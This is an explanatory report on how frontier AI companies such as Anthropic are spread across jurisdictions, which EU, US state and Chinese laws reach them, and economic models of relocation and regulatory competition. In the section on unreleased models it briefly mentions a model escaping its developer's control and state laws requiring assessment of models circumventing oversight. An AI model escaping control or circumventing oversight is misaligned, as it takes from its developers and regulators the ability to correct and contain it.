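# Frontier AI companies and the states that govern them: relocation, lobbying and who should be bound

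## What is a frontier developer made of, and where are the parts?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Perhaps a dozen companies fit the description. Most are headquartered in the United States, several in China, and a few elsewhere. They sell to customers worldwide, run their models in data centres in more than one country, and depend on chips made mostly in Taiwan. Several governments therefore have power over some part of such a company, but no government has power over all of it.

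A frontier AI company has a legal seat, leaders and staff, chips and data centres, model weights, investors and banks, and customers. Some of these could move abroad in an afternoon, while others would take many years. Lawmakers who propose a strict AI law tend to hear that the companies will leave, which is hard to assess without knowing which parts would move.

Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude chatbot, is the easiest developer to examine part by part because it has had to disclose its finances. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public.

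### The parts and what holds them in place

The **legal seat** is the place whose company law governs the firm. It is one of the easier parts to move, requiring a board decision, a shareholder vote and paperwork, and on its own it matters least. Alibaba, the Chinese group behind the Qwen models, has its parent company in the Cayman Islands, but its leaders and most of its staff work in China, where officials can summon them wherever the company is registered. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and its official address is also a formality. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the "principal executive offices" on the cover of the filing are a mail drop in downtown San Francisco.

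Still, moving Anthropic abroad would mean rebuilding its legal structure under another country's company law, if that law allowed it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profit. Its seven founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), so a very small group of people would decide whether to leave.

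**Leaders and staff** are few for a company of this value. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, with over $6.6 million of yearly revenue per employee. Flying them all abroad would be easy, but they would need work permits, homes and schools, and anyone who preferred to stay could join a local competitor. In practice, a workforce shifts abroad mainly through new hiring. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Anthropic planned to triple its staff outside the United States, with more than 100 new posts in Dublin, London and Zurich and a first Asian office in Tokyo. London has drawn other American developers too. Governments also influence where staff can work, because they issue the visas. According to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq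 IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), Anthropic warned investors of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

**Chips and data centres** are the hardest part to move. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in buildings that draw as much power as a town, and the permits and grid connections for such a building can take years. Anthropic rents most of its capacity on long contracts. Its amended filing of 2 November put its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026); Mint gave $900.9 billion. Nearly all of that is for computing. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that many of the agreements allow no cancellation, or require payment whether or not Anthropic uses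 the capacity, so the company would still have these obligations if it moved to another country.

A developer can move computing work between data centres without moving the machines. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as a single pool and assigns each job to wherever it is most productive. In principle, the company could move a job from a site in one country to a site in another, provided the second site had spare capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took on $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its multi-year deals, and gave this as a main reason for its operating loss that quarter. A developer leaving a country in a hurry would need to buy much more capacity in the same market.

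It would also be buying chips from the same four suppliers. All are American companies, and US export controls (laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons) can still apply to their chips abroad. IANS reported that Anthropic told investors future controls "could limit where we or our partners are able to build data centers". The share of computing already outside the United States is not public for Anthropic or its large American competitors, although some of those competitors have announced data centres abroad, for instance in the Gulf.

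**Model weights** are the billions of numbers, sometimes more than a trillion, that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A developer may spend months and billions of dollars producing them, but they are the easiest part of the company to move. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes less than half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit line. A business also needs someone to run the weights on a great many chips to serve millions of users, and someone to train a successor before competitors overtake the model. In many cases copies are probably already abroad, because a data centre that runs a model has to hold its weights, though developers who keep their weights secret do not publish where the copies are. Other developers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek and the French company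 Mistral, have put the weights of many models online for anyone to download, and no later law can recall those copies.

**Investors and banks** that can supply sums as large as a frontier developer raises are not easy to find everywhere, even though money crosses borders freely. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from its November share sale and the private placement beside it. The share sale was the largest in history, breaking the record SpaceX set in June, and both sales were American. Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq under US securities law, though the company also planned to offer them to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and parts of Europe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

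Anthropic's backers are also its suppliers. Amazon and Google own shares in the company, sell it computing power, resell Claude to their cloud customers and compete with it. Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, all took part in the private placement in November. If Anthropic fell out with Google over a move abroad, it would risk losing chips, a sales channel and a large shareholder.

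**Customers** stay where they are when a developer moves. By Anthropic's own count, nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude in September 2025 came from outside the United States. That figure does not give the foreign share of sales, because it measures use and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. A developer can serve customers from almost anywhere with chips and a good connection, but it cannot escape their governments' authority and still keep them as customers.

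### Where the main developers sit

Anthropic is the first standalone frontier company to list its shares. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has put off its own listing until next year. xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. For developers other than Anthropic, the table gives only broad, commonly known facts.

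| Developer | Legal seat and head office | Leaders and staff | Chips and data centres | Weights | Investors | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware; San Francisco | Mostly US, offices abroad | Largely rented, mainly Nvidia chips; share abroad not public | Secret for flagship models | Microsoft, SoftBank and others; unlisted | Worldwide |
| Anthropic | Delaware; San Francisco | About 5,300; offices in Europe and Asia-Pacific | Largely rented; Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips; share abroad not public | Secret | Nasdaq-listed; Amazon and Google hold large stakes | Worldwide, mostly businesses by revenue |
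| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet: Delaware; Mountain View, California | Led from London; staff there and in California | Google's own chips and data centres on several continents; share of AI work abroad not public | Secret for Gemini, published for Gemma | Alphabet, Nasdaq-listed | Worldwide, through Google's products |
| Meta | US; Menlo Park, California | Mostly US | Own data centres, mainly US, some in Europe; share of AI work abroad not public | Published for Llama | Nasdaq-listed, founder in control | Worldwide, through its social networks |
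| xAI | US; part of SpaceX | Mostly US | Nvidia chips, own sites around Memphis, Tennessee; share abroad not public | Published for some older models | SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Worldwide |
| Mistral | France; Paris | Mostly France | Nvidia chips, rented and own; split by country not public | Published for many models | European and American, including the Dutch firm ASML | Worldwide, strongest in Europe |
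| DeepSeek | China; Hangzhou | China | Nvidia and Huawei chips; amount and sites not public | Published | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | Worldwide, through its app and free weights |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Cayman Islands; Hangzhou | Mostly China | Own cloud, in China and abroad; share of AI work abroad not public | Published for many models | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | China; users of free weights anywhere |

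Google and Meta own much of the computing capacity they use, so they decide where to put it. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the building plans of compute providers, companies that own and rent out the data centres where models are trained and run. One of Anthropic's providers is SpaceX, which owns a competitor. A law that covered only developers would miss some of the companies that choose the sites.

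### Home, host and market states

A developer's home state is the state where it has its legal seat, its leadership and most of its staff. Usually all three are in the same country. When they are not, the location of the leadership and staff is the better guide, so Alibaba's home state is China. Google DeepMind is harder to classify because its leaders are in London but it is part of an American company, whose home state is the United States. A host state is any other state where a developer has data centres or subsidiaries. A market state is one where the developer sells or offers its models.

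Suppose Anthropic has finished a new version of Claude and wants to sell it everywhere next week. The United States is the home state and can act on the whole company. The White House has a framework for AI models before their release, and *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic cites this framework among its risks. The Pentagon has already designated the company a supply-chain risk. Britain is a host state, so its authorities can tax the local subsidiary, inspect the office and question the employees, even if Anthropic sells nothing there. South Korea is a market state and can set conditions for selling the new model to Koreans. Ireland is both a host state and a market state. Permission from one of these governments does not bind the others, so all of them can make demands about the same model in the same week.

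Taiwan could cut off a developer's supply of chips from TSMC without being the company's home or host state. This is one reason people suggest regulating chip makers.

How a developer can respond to a rule it dislikes depends on what triggers the rule. A location-triggered rule applies because the company or its equipment is in the territory, and it stops applying once they move away. A market-triggered rule applies because the product is offered in the territory, wherever the developer is based. Moving its headquarters doesn't help, so the developer has to comply or stop selling there.

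### Leaving, staying and losing ground

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard vocabulary for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a state can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave, but people who can leave easily may not bother to complain. For a developer, voice means lobbying, lawsuits, campaign money and public argument. A developer can gain from threatening to leave without actually leaving, so its threats are poor evidence of its plans.

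Relocation is full exit, in which a developer moves its corporate seat, leadership, staff, computing and model weights out of its home state's reach. A company that re-registers in another country but leaves its researchers in California has not relocated in this sense. In a partial exit, which is much cheaper, the developer withholds a product from one market or places one part of the business elsewhere, and otherwise stays. Either kind of exit can serve regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that a more lenient law applies to it.

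Displacement doesn't fit Hirschman's pair of exit and voice, because activity passes to competitors in other countries while every company stays where it was. If one state made its developers spend an extra six months on safety tests, they might comply and lose customers to a foreign rival that releases models sooner. The law would then apply to every company it was meant to reach, but govern a smaller share of the world's AI. Developers also worry about losing ground to one another. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Displacement would be a problem even if no developer could relocate, so proof that companies cannot move would not settle the argument about strict laws.

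If a developer can escape a rule by moving, the rule applies to the wrong actor or in too few states. For example, a duty to test new models might fall only on companies headquartered in one country. If a company moved its headquarters, the legislature could place the duty on something that stays behind, such as the data centres, or on anyone who sells to the country's residents. It could also seek an agreement with the states the company might move to. Each remedy has drawbacks, and none is worth adopting if the developer could never have left. The first step is therefore to establish how far developers can and do move, and what they do when they stay.

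## Which governments' laws reach a developer that sits elsewhere?

Most of the main AI laws apply when a developer enters a country's market, wherever it is based, just as a Japanese carmaker has to meet a country's exhaust limits for every car it ships there. But the laws require different connections to the territory, and a single statute can tie some duties to sales and others to where people work, so a developer abroad has to check the exact wording.

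### The European Union

Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the law applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a model and offers it under its own name. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks, as every frontier model can. The Act also covers models offered for free, as the law firm White & Case pointed out in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024). If OpenAI in San Francisco and Mistral in Paris both offer a model to Europeans, both have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and, if it is among the most capable, assess its risks and report serious incidents.

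Article 2 also covers a company abroad when people in the Union use the output of its AI system, even if the company never sold the system there. A New York recruiter who ranked job applicants with such a system and sent the ranking to a client in Paris would be covered. The legislators wrote in Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that they wanted to prevent circumvention. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, quote the recital as covering output "intended to be used in the Union". That wording is narrower than the article, which contains no test of intention, so a company that didn't intend its output to be used in the Union could argue that the Act doesn't apply to it.

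Yew and colleagues also describe ways to profit from the European market while staying outside the Act. A company could have an employee outside the Union read the system's output and make a decision, then argue that only the human decision reached Europe. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they had found little documented avoidance by 2025. It might work for a company that screens loan applications, but it is unlikely to work for one that sells a chatbot, because its customers receive the output itself.

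A provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before offering a general-purpose model there, although some openly licensed models are exempt. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers the regulator's questions. The Act also places duties on importers and distributors of AI systems, but the law firm Freshfields notes that these roles do not exist for general-purpose models. If a foreign developer ignored the Act, the European Commission would therefore have no importer to pursue instead.

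The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic reported revenue of roughly $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. Collecting such a fine from a company with no European assets would be slow, but the Commission can also order a provider to withdraw its model from the market. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. The Commission has been able to fine providers only since 2 August 2026, which is too recent to show how hard it will press a company based abroad.

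### California, New York and Illinois

All three American states with a frontier AI law apply it only to developers of very large models, and reserve most duties for those with high revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law's text, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Neither this definition nor that of "deploy", which means to make a model available to a third party, mentions California. Read literally, the law covers a company in Hangzhou that has no customers in California. An older California law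 on disclosing training data is narrower. It applies when a developer makes a system "publicly available to Californians", according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

In practice, California cannot govern a company with no link to the state, because an American court needs such a link before it can hear a case. Selling to the state's residents is usually enough. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Keeping the servers elsewhere is also a weak defence. Yew and colleagues describe a case under an Illinois law on biometric data in which Google argued that its conduct took place in the cloud. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet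 address. No court seems to have tested SB 53 in this way yet.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Deploying means making a model available to a third party, so a chatbot that New Yorkers can use should qualify wherever its developer is based. A model that nobody can buy would also qualify if a team in Manhattan helped to develop it. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement must list the company's principal place of business and each of its New York offices, so the legislators presumably expected filings from companies based elsewhere.

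Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill that preceded the signed version, describes the required connection with the state in almost the same words as New York's law. From January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model in Illinois, even if it does only part of that work there. The duties to publish a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year begin in 2028.

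New York's act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the version that the New York State Legislature published in April 2026. In late 2026, therefore, only California can enforce its frontier law, and only through its Attorney General. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the largest single fine that Anthropic could face in the EU. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, rising to $3 million for later ones. A frontier developer would not do anything expensive to avoid fines of this size. California's SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

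### China

China's main rules also depend on where a service is offered. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They apply to foreign companies that serve that public, but not to companies or research institutes that build or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

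If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the cyberspace regulator can call on other bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. The regulator can do this even if the company has no staff or money in China. This matters little to OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. But China is the home market for DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the rules would still apply to them if they moved their head offices to Singapore and kept serving the Chinese public.

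### A model that never leaves the company

Most of these rules start to apply when someone offers a model to someone else. A developer usually runs a new model internally before releasing it, and could decide never to release it. An unreleased model could still do harm abroad, for instance if thieves took the weights or it escaped its developer's control.

The EU AI Act (2024) largely does not cover this case. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Yew and colleagues warn that the scientific exclusion does not clearly rule out commercial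 research, so a company could label much of its ordinary product work as research and development.

If staff use an unreleased model every day to write the company's software, though, that is no longer just research. Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service in the Union, and the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use. But the definition covers AI systems, meaning finished tools, not the models inside them. White & Case go further than the definition by also listing own use of a general-purpose model among the triggers.

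Recital 97 partly resolves the difference. If a provider builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines follow the recital and treat essential internal use as placing a model on the Union market. On this reading, an unreleased model that filters every answer a European customer receives could fall under the Act. A model used only to design its successor in a San Francisco office probably would not, at least until the successor went on sale. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a developer could contest either result.

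The American states go further here. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of that risk. New York's act and Illinois's engrossed bill impose a similar duty. All three rely on the developer's own assessments, and none requires permission to keep using the model. Under its scope clause, New York's act would not apply to a company that trained and ran a model entirely in Texas and offered it to nobody in New York.

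Market-triggered rules also have little force against a developer with no sales there to lose. A company abroad that publishes its weights for Europeans to download has placed a model on the market, but it may have no European sales for the Commission to threaten. An order to withdraw the model would not affect copies already downloaded. Article 2 of the EU Act also excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

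### When one market's rule spreads

A law can change what companies do in places where it doesn't apply. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after cases in which companies chose to follow EU rules worldwide because one version of a product was cheaper than two. This is the de facto form of the effect. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rule. The political scientist David Vogel had already described an example, the California effect, in *Trading Up* (1995). After California set stricter exhaust standards than the rest of the United States, Congress later raised the national standard to match, and in 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer standards.

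Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* sets out five conditions from Bradford's book. The market must be large compared with the alternatives, so that a company loses more by leaving than by complying. The regulator needs the expertise and penalties to enforce the rule, and lawmakers must want strict standards. What they regulate must be hard to move out of their reach. Finally, making a separate version for the strict market must cost more than selling the compliant version everywhere.

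Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung were the first to apply the idea to AI in detail, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which they based on the draft EU Act. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act were likely to produce both forms of the effect. They expected the de facto form especially at large American technology companies whose systems the draft classed as high-risk, such as hiring software. Their study came out before ChatGPT and before legislators settled the rules on general-purpose models, so its conclusions do not carry over directly to frontier developers.

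Frontier models meet some of the conditions easily. The EU is a very large market, and its customers stay where they are. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems and models into compliance, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. They also cite an estimate of up to 17% on top of development costs, but this probably doesn't hold for training budgets in the billions, because much of the work is testing and documentation, whose cost does not rise in proportion to computing costs. Regulatory capacity is the weakest condition, since the Commission has barely begun to use its powers.

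The cost of a separate version depends on the duty. Developers don't want to train a frontier model twice, so a rule that changes the training data or the training itself is likely to affect customers everywhere, as is a safety test that leads a developer to fix the model before release. But a developer can add a warning label, a content filter or an age check for users in one country only. Developers have also sometimes released products late in the EU or not at all. A Brussels effect is therefore plausible for rules about how developers build and test their models, but much less so for rules about what users see.

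Josephson asked the same question about California before the state had a frontier law, so his estimates are one author's judgements and not based on measured effects. He put the chance of a de facto effect at about 80% for rules on personal data in training sets, because a developer cannot tell which records come from Californians. He gave the same figure for rules like the draft EU Act, but only about 20% for rules based on the amount of computing used to train a model. He saw little public demand for compute-based rules and thought a developer could sell Californians an earlier, less-trained copy.

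California then passed a law, SB 53, that does use a computing threshold, and New York and Illinois copied it. Governor Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as using the same core template. The copying did not always make the rules stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, and Illinois added a yearly audit. These laws don't refute Josephson's 20%, which concerned what companies would do voluntarily.

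Evidence for the de facto form is thinner. Anyone can read a safety framework on a public website, so California's publication duty automatically benefits people elsewhere. But the legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law may not be the reason a developer publishes one today.

At least one American bill draws on the EU's rules for AI. In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. The sponsor evidently considered the EU requirements an adequate substitute, though a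 bill is weak evidence of European influence on American law.

Countries with smaller markets can demand less of developers before companies start to withdraw. This follows from Bradford's first condition. If a testing rule costs a developer $100 million a year however many customers the country has, a developer that earns $2 billion a year there will pay, while one that earns $80 million does better to leave. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the United Kingdom lacks "the EU's market-shaping power" and America's direct influence over the industry.

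British rules could still be useful. If the UK accepted the documents that developers already prepare for the EU, compliance would cost almost nothing extra and no developer would leave over it. The UK also hosts Google DeepMind's leaders, so its leverage does not come only from its market. Ritchie and colleagues themselves propose a British regulator for the most advanced AI development.

### A developer moves its seat out of California

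Suppose that in February 2027, with all three state laws in effect, a large developer moves its legal seat and leadership from San Francisco to a country with no frontier AI law. It keeps some researchers in San Francisco and continues to sell in the EU and throughout the United States.

| Rule | After the move | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | No change: the company was already outside the Union and already needed a representative there | Leaving the EU market |
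| SB 53, framework and reports on models and incidents | Still apply; sales and an office in California give its courts a link to the company | Probably cutting every tie with California |
| SB 53, summaries on internal use | Still apply on the wording; untested for use abroad | Unclear, since the text names no link to the state |
| SB 53, protection of whistleblowers | Still covers staff in California; doubtful for staff abroad | Moving the staff |
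| California's older law on training data | Still applies | Withdrawing from Californian users |
| New York's RAISE Act | Still applies to every frontier model on offer to New Yorkers | Ending development, deployment and operation in the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure statement still due; framework and audit from 2028 | Ending development, deployment and operation in the state |
| China's Interim Measures | No change: they apply only if the company serves the public in mainland China | Not serving that public |

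The move would gain the developer almost nothing, because none of these laws applies only to companies with headquarters in California. To avoid them, the developer would have to give up its customers in the EU and in at least three American states, and blocking users state by state would be awkward for a product that businesses use nationwide. The new home government could also add its own rules.

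The developer would gain more by moving its most capable model along with its seat. It could train that model abroad, let only its staff there use it, and sell weaker models to everyone else. The EU's duties would probably not apply to the internal model unless it were essential to a product on sale in Europe. New York's act would not apply either, and the Illinois disclosure rule probably wouldn't. California's wording would still cover the model, but the Attorney General would have to learn of it and persuade a court that California could regulate a model with no users in the state. Of the governments in this example, only the new home state would have clear authority over it.

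## When do firms move to escape rules, in theory and in other industries?

A developer would gain little under today's AI laws by moving its seat, but a future law could apply to companies based on where they work. Such a law could backfire if companies moved somewhere more lenient. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called this "regulatory flight" and listed it among the open questions about governing frontier AI. Several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

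Anderljung and colleagues suggest rules that apply to any company selling in a country's market, since few people would emigrate to get a different chatbot. They also consider requiring a licence to develop a model, partly because thieves could steal one before its release. A developer could avoid that requirement by training abroad, unless the country also barred models trained without a licence.

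### The relocation condition

A company that dislikes a rule can stay and comply or try to move. It can compare the two options by adding up the expected costs and profits of each over the same period, say ten years, in today's money.

Let H be the cost of the home state's location-triggered rules, N the cost of such rules in the new home, and K the cost of market-triggered rules wherever the company sells. A company that stays pays H + K, and a company that moves pays N + K. The cost it escapes, E, is the difference:

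E = (H + K) − (N + K) = H − N

K cancels out, so market-triggered rules give a company no reason to relocate if regulators can enforce them equally well after the move. A company that intends to break the rules may gain from moving its staff and bank accounts out of regulators' reach.

Against E stand five other quantities:

- M is the one-off cost of moving staff, equipment and contracts.
- S is the profit on sales lost because of the move, for example to customers who buy only from domestic suppliers.
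- I is the cost of worse or dearer inputs in the new home, such as skilled staff, parts, power and capital.
- p is the probability that someone, usually the home state, stops the move.
- F is what a failed attempt costs the company, including money already spent, fines and a damaged relationship with its government.

If the attempt succeeds, the company gains E − M − S − I. If it fails, the company loses F. Trying is worthwhile when (1 − p)(E − M − S − I) − pF is above zero, which rearranges to:

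E > M + S + I + F × p/(1 − p)

The last term grows quickly as the chance of being stopped rises. It equals a quarter of F when that chance is 20%, F at 50%, and nine times F at 90%. A home state deters attempts only if a failed one would harm the company. Otherwise the company might as well try, however poor its chances.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Over ten years, a software company expects to spend $400 million on market-triggered rules and $100 million on location-triggered ones. The new home's own rules would cost $20 million, so E is $80 million. Moving would cost $30 million, plus $20 million in lost sales and $10 million in higher input costs. A failed attempt would cost $40 million. If the chance of being stopped is 20%, the right-hand side is $70 million and the company tries to move. At 50% it is $100 million and the company stays. A lobbyist who told the legislature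 that the company could save $500 million by leaving would overstate the gain about sixfold.

Suppose the legislature now rewrites half of the location-triggered rules so that they apply to anyone who sells in the country. E falls to $30 million, and the company stays even if nobody would stop it from leaving.

A manufacturer facing the same rules would also stay if its factory cost $300 million to move. But if it were choosing a site for its next factory, the cost of moving, M, would be close to zero because nothing had been built yet. An industry can therefore shift abroad over decades as firms build new factories there, even if no existing factory moves.

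A company that meets the condition may still stay, because lobbying against a rule or quietly ignoring it can cost less than moving or complying.

### Does competition between governments weaken rules?

The law professor William Cary accused Delaware in 1974 of leading a "race for the bottom", in which American states relaxed their company law to attract registrations and the fees they brought. The same argument applies to any rule on companies that can move.

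Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two states each host half of an industry. Each half is worth 6 to its state, and strict rules are worth 4 to each state's residents. If both states are strict, each gets 10. If one relaxes its rules, the whole industry moves there, so that state gets 12 and the other gets 4. If both relax, the industry stays where it was and each gets 6. Each state does better by relaxing, whatever the other does, so both relax and get 6, when they would have got 10 by staying strict.

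If the industry can't move, a state that relaxes its rules gains nothing and loses 4. The race therefore happens only if companies meet the relocation condition or governments believe they do, so a convincing bluff would be enough to start it.

The economist Charles Tiebout gave reasons for optimism about competition between governments in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). In his model, people choose a town for its mix of taxes and services, so a town that charges too much or provides the wrong things loses residents. This pushes local governments to supply what people want at a reasonable price. In 1977, Ralph Winter answered Cary with similar reasoning. If Delaware's law let managers cheat shareholders, he argued, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, and managers would have a reason to register their companies elsewhere.

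Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab applied the idea to pollution in 1988. In their model, many small communities compete for investment, and the residents who earn the wages also breathe the smoke, so they choose efficient standards, neither too strict nor too lax. But if a community in the model has to tax capital to pay for its services, it sets its pollution standards too low, because each new factory then brings in tax revenue as well as wages.

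Much of the disagreement depends on who bears the harm. Tiebout assumed that one town's choices do not affect other towns. When they do, a lenient government can collect the jobs and fees while people elsewhere suffer most of the damage, and competition gives it no reason to stop. Tiebout also assumed that there are many towns to choose from and free movement between them. Those assumptions are far from true of an industry that only a handful of countries can host.

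### Governments and companies as players

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model how governments and AI companies respond to each other over regulation. The model starts with one country's government deciding whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, and companies can respond by leaving the market. Companies tend to comply when evasion costs more than compliance, or when they fear harsher rules later. Evasion lasts where the government lacks the technical skill or political will to close loopholes.

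Once many countries play at the same time, the result can take four forms.

| Outcome | When it arises | Example from Lancieri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments tolerate some evasion to avoid conflict or keep their autonomy; compliance is fairly cheap and companies save little by selling one product everywhere | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
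| International harmonisation | Differences between rules become so costly that governments agree to bridge them, often with companies' support | Review of large international mergers |
| Unilateral imposition, or the Brussels effect | A powerful market regulates early and strictly, separate versions cost too much, and other governments do not push back hard | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
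| Global fragmentation | Governments insist on their own AI regimes whatever the cost, usually for security or national identity | China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems |

Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), the journal article behind the model, describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. If a government ignores what companies do beyond its borders, they have room for arbitrage. It can close the gap by extending its law abroad or requiring a special version of the product, but if several governments do so, companies face conflicting orders and lose the savings of a single global product. Harmonisation would reduce both problems, but competing governments would have to agree on it.

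Lancieri and colleagues expected "strategic fragmentation", in which governments guard their independence over matters such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where both sides gain. They thought global rules or a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. Their model contains no estimates of costs or probabilities, so this forecast is a judgement about politics rather than a result of the model.

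Moving the head office plays only a small part in the model. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that companies might shift operations to the United States after President Trump's executive order of January 2025 signalled light regulation, but they worry more about companies that influence the rules without relocating. They warn that harmonisation could result from companies persuading governments everywhere to adopt weak rules.

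### Factories and pollution rules

Economists have studied relocation most thoroughly in manufacturing. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that strict environmental rules push polluting production to countries with lax ones. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed two decades of tests and found real but small effects, concentrated in a few industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

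The low cost of complying helps to explain why. In 2005, American paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent about 1% of their turnover on complying with environmental rules, and the average manufacturing plant spent 0.4%. Trade shifts a little more readily than factories do. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite a study of American industries between 1977 and 1986, in which a 1% rise in pollution-control spending was associated with a rise in net imports of 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. In their own study of 42 countries, differences in energy prices explained only 0.01% of the variation in trade.

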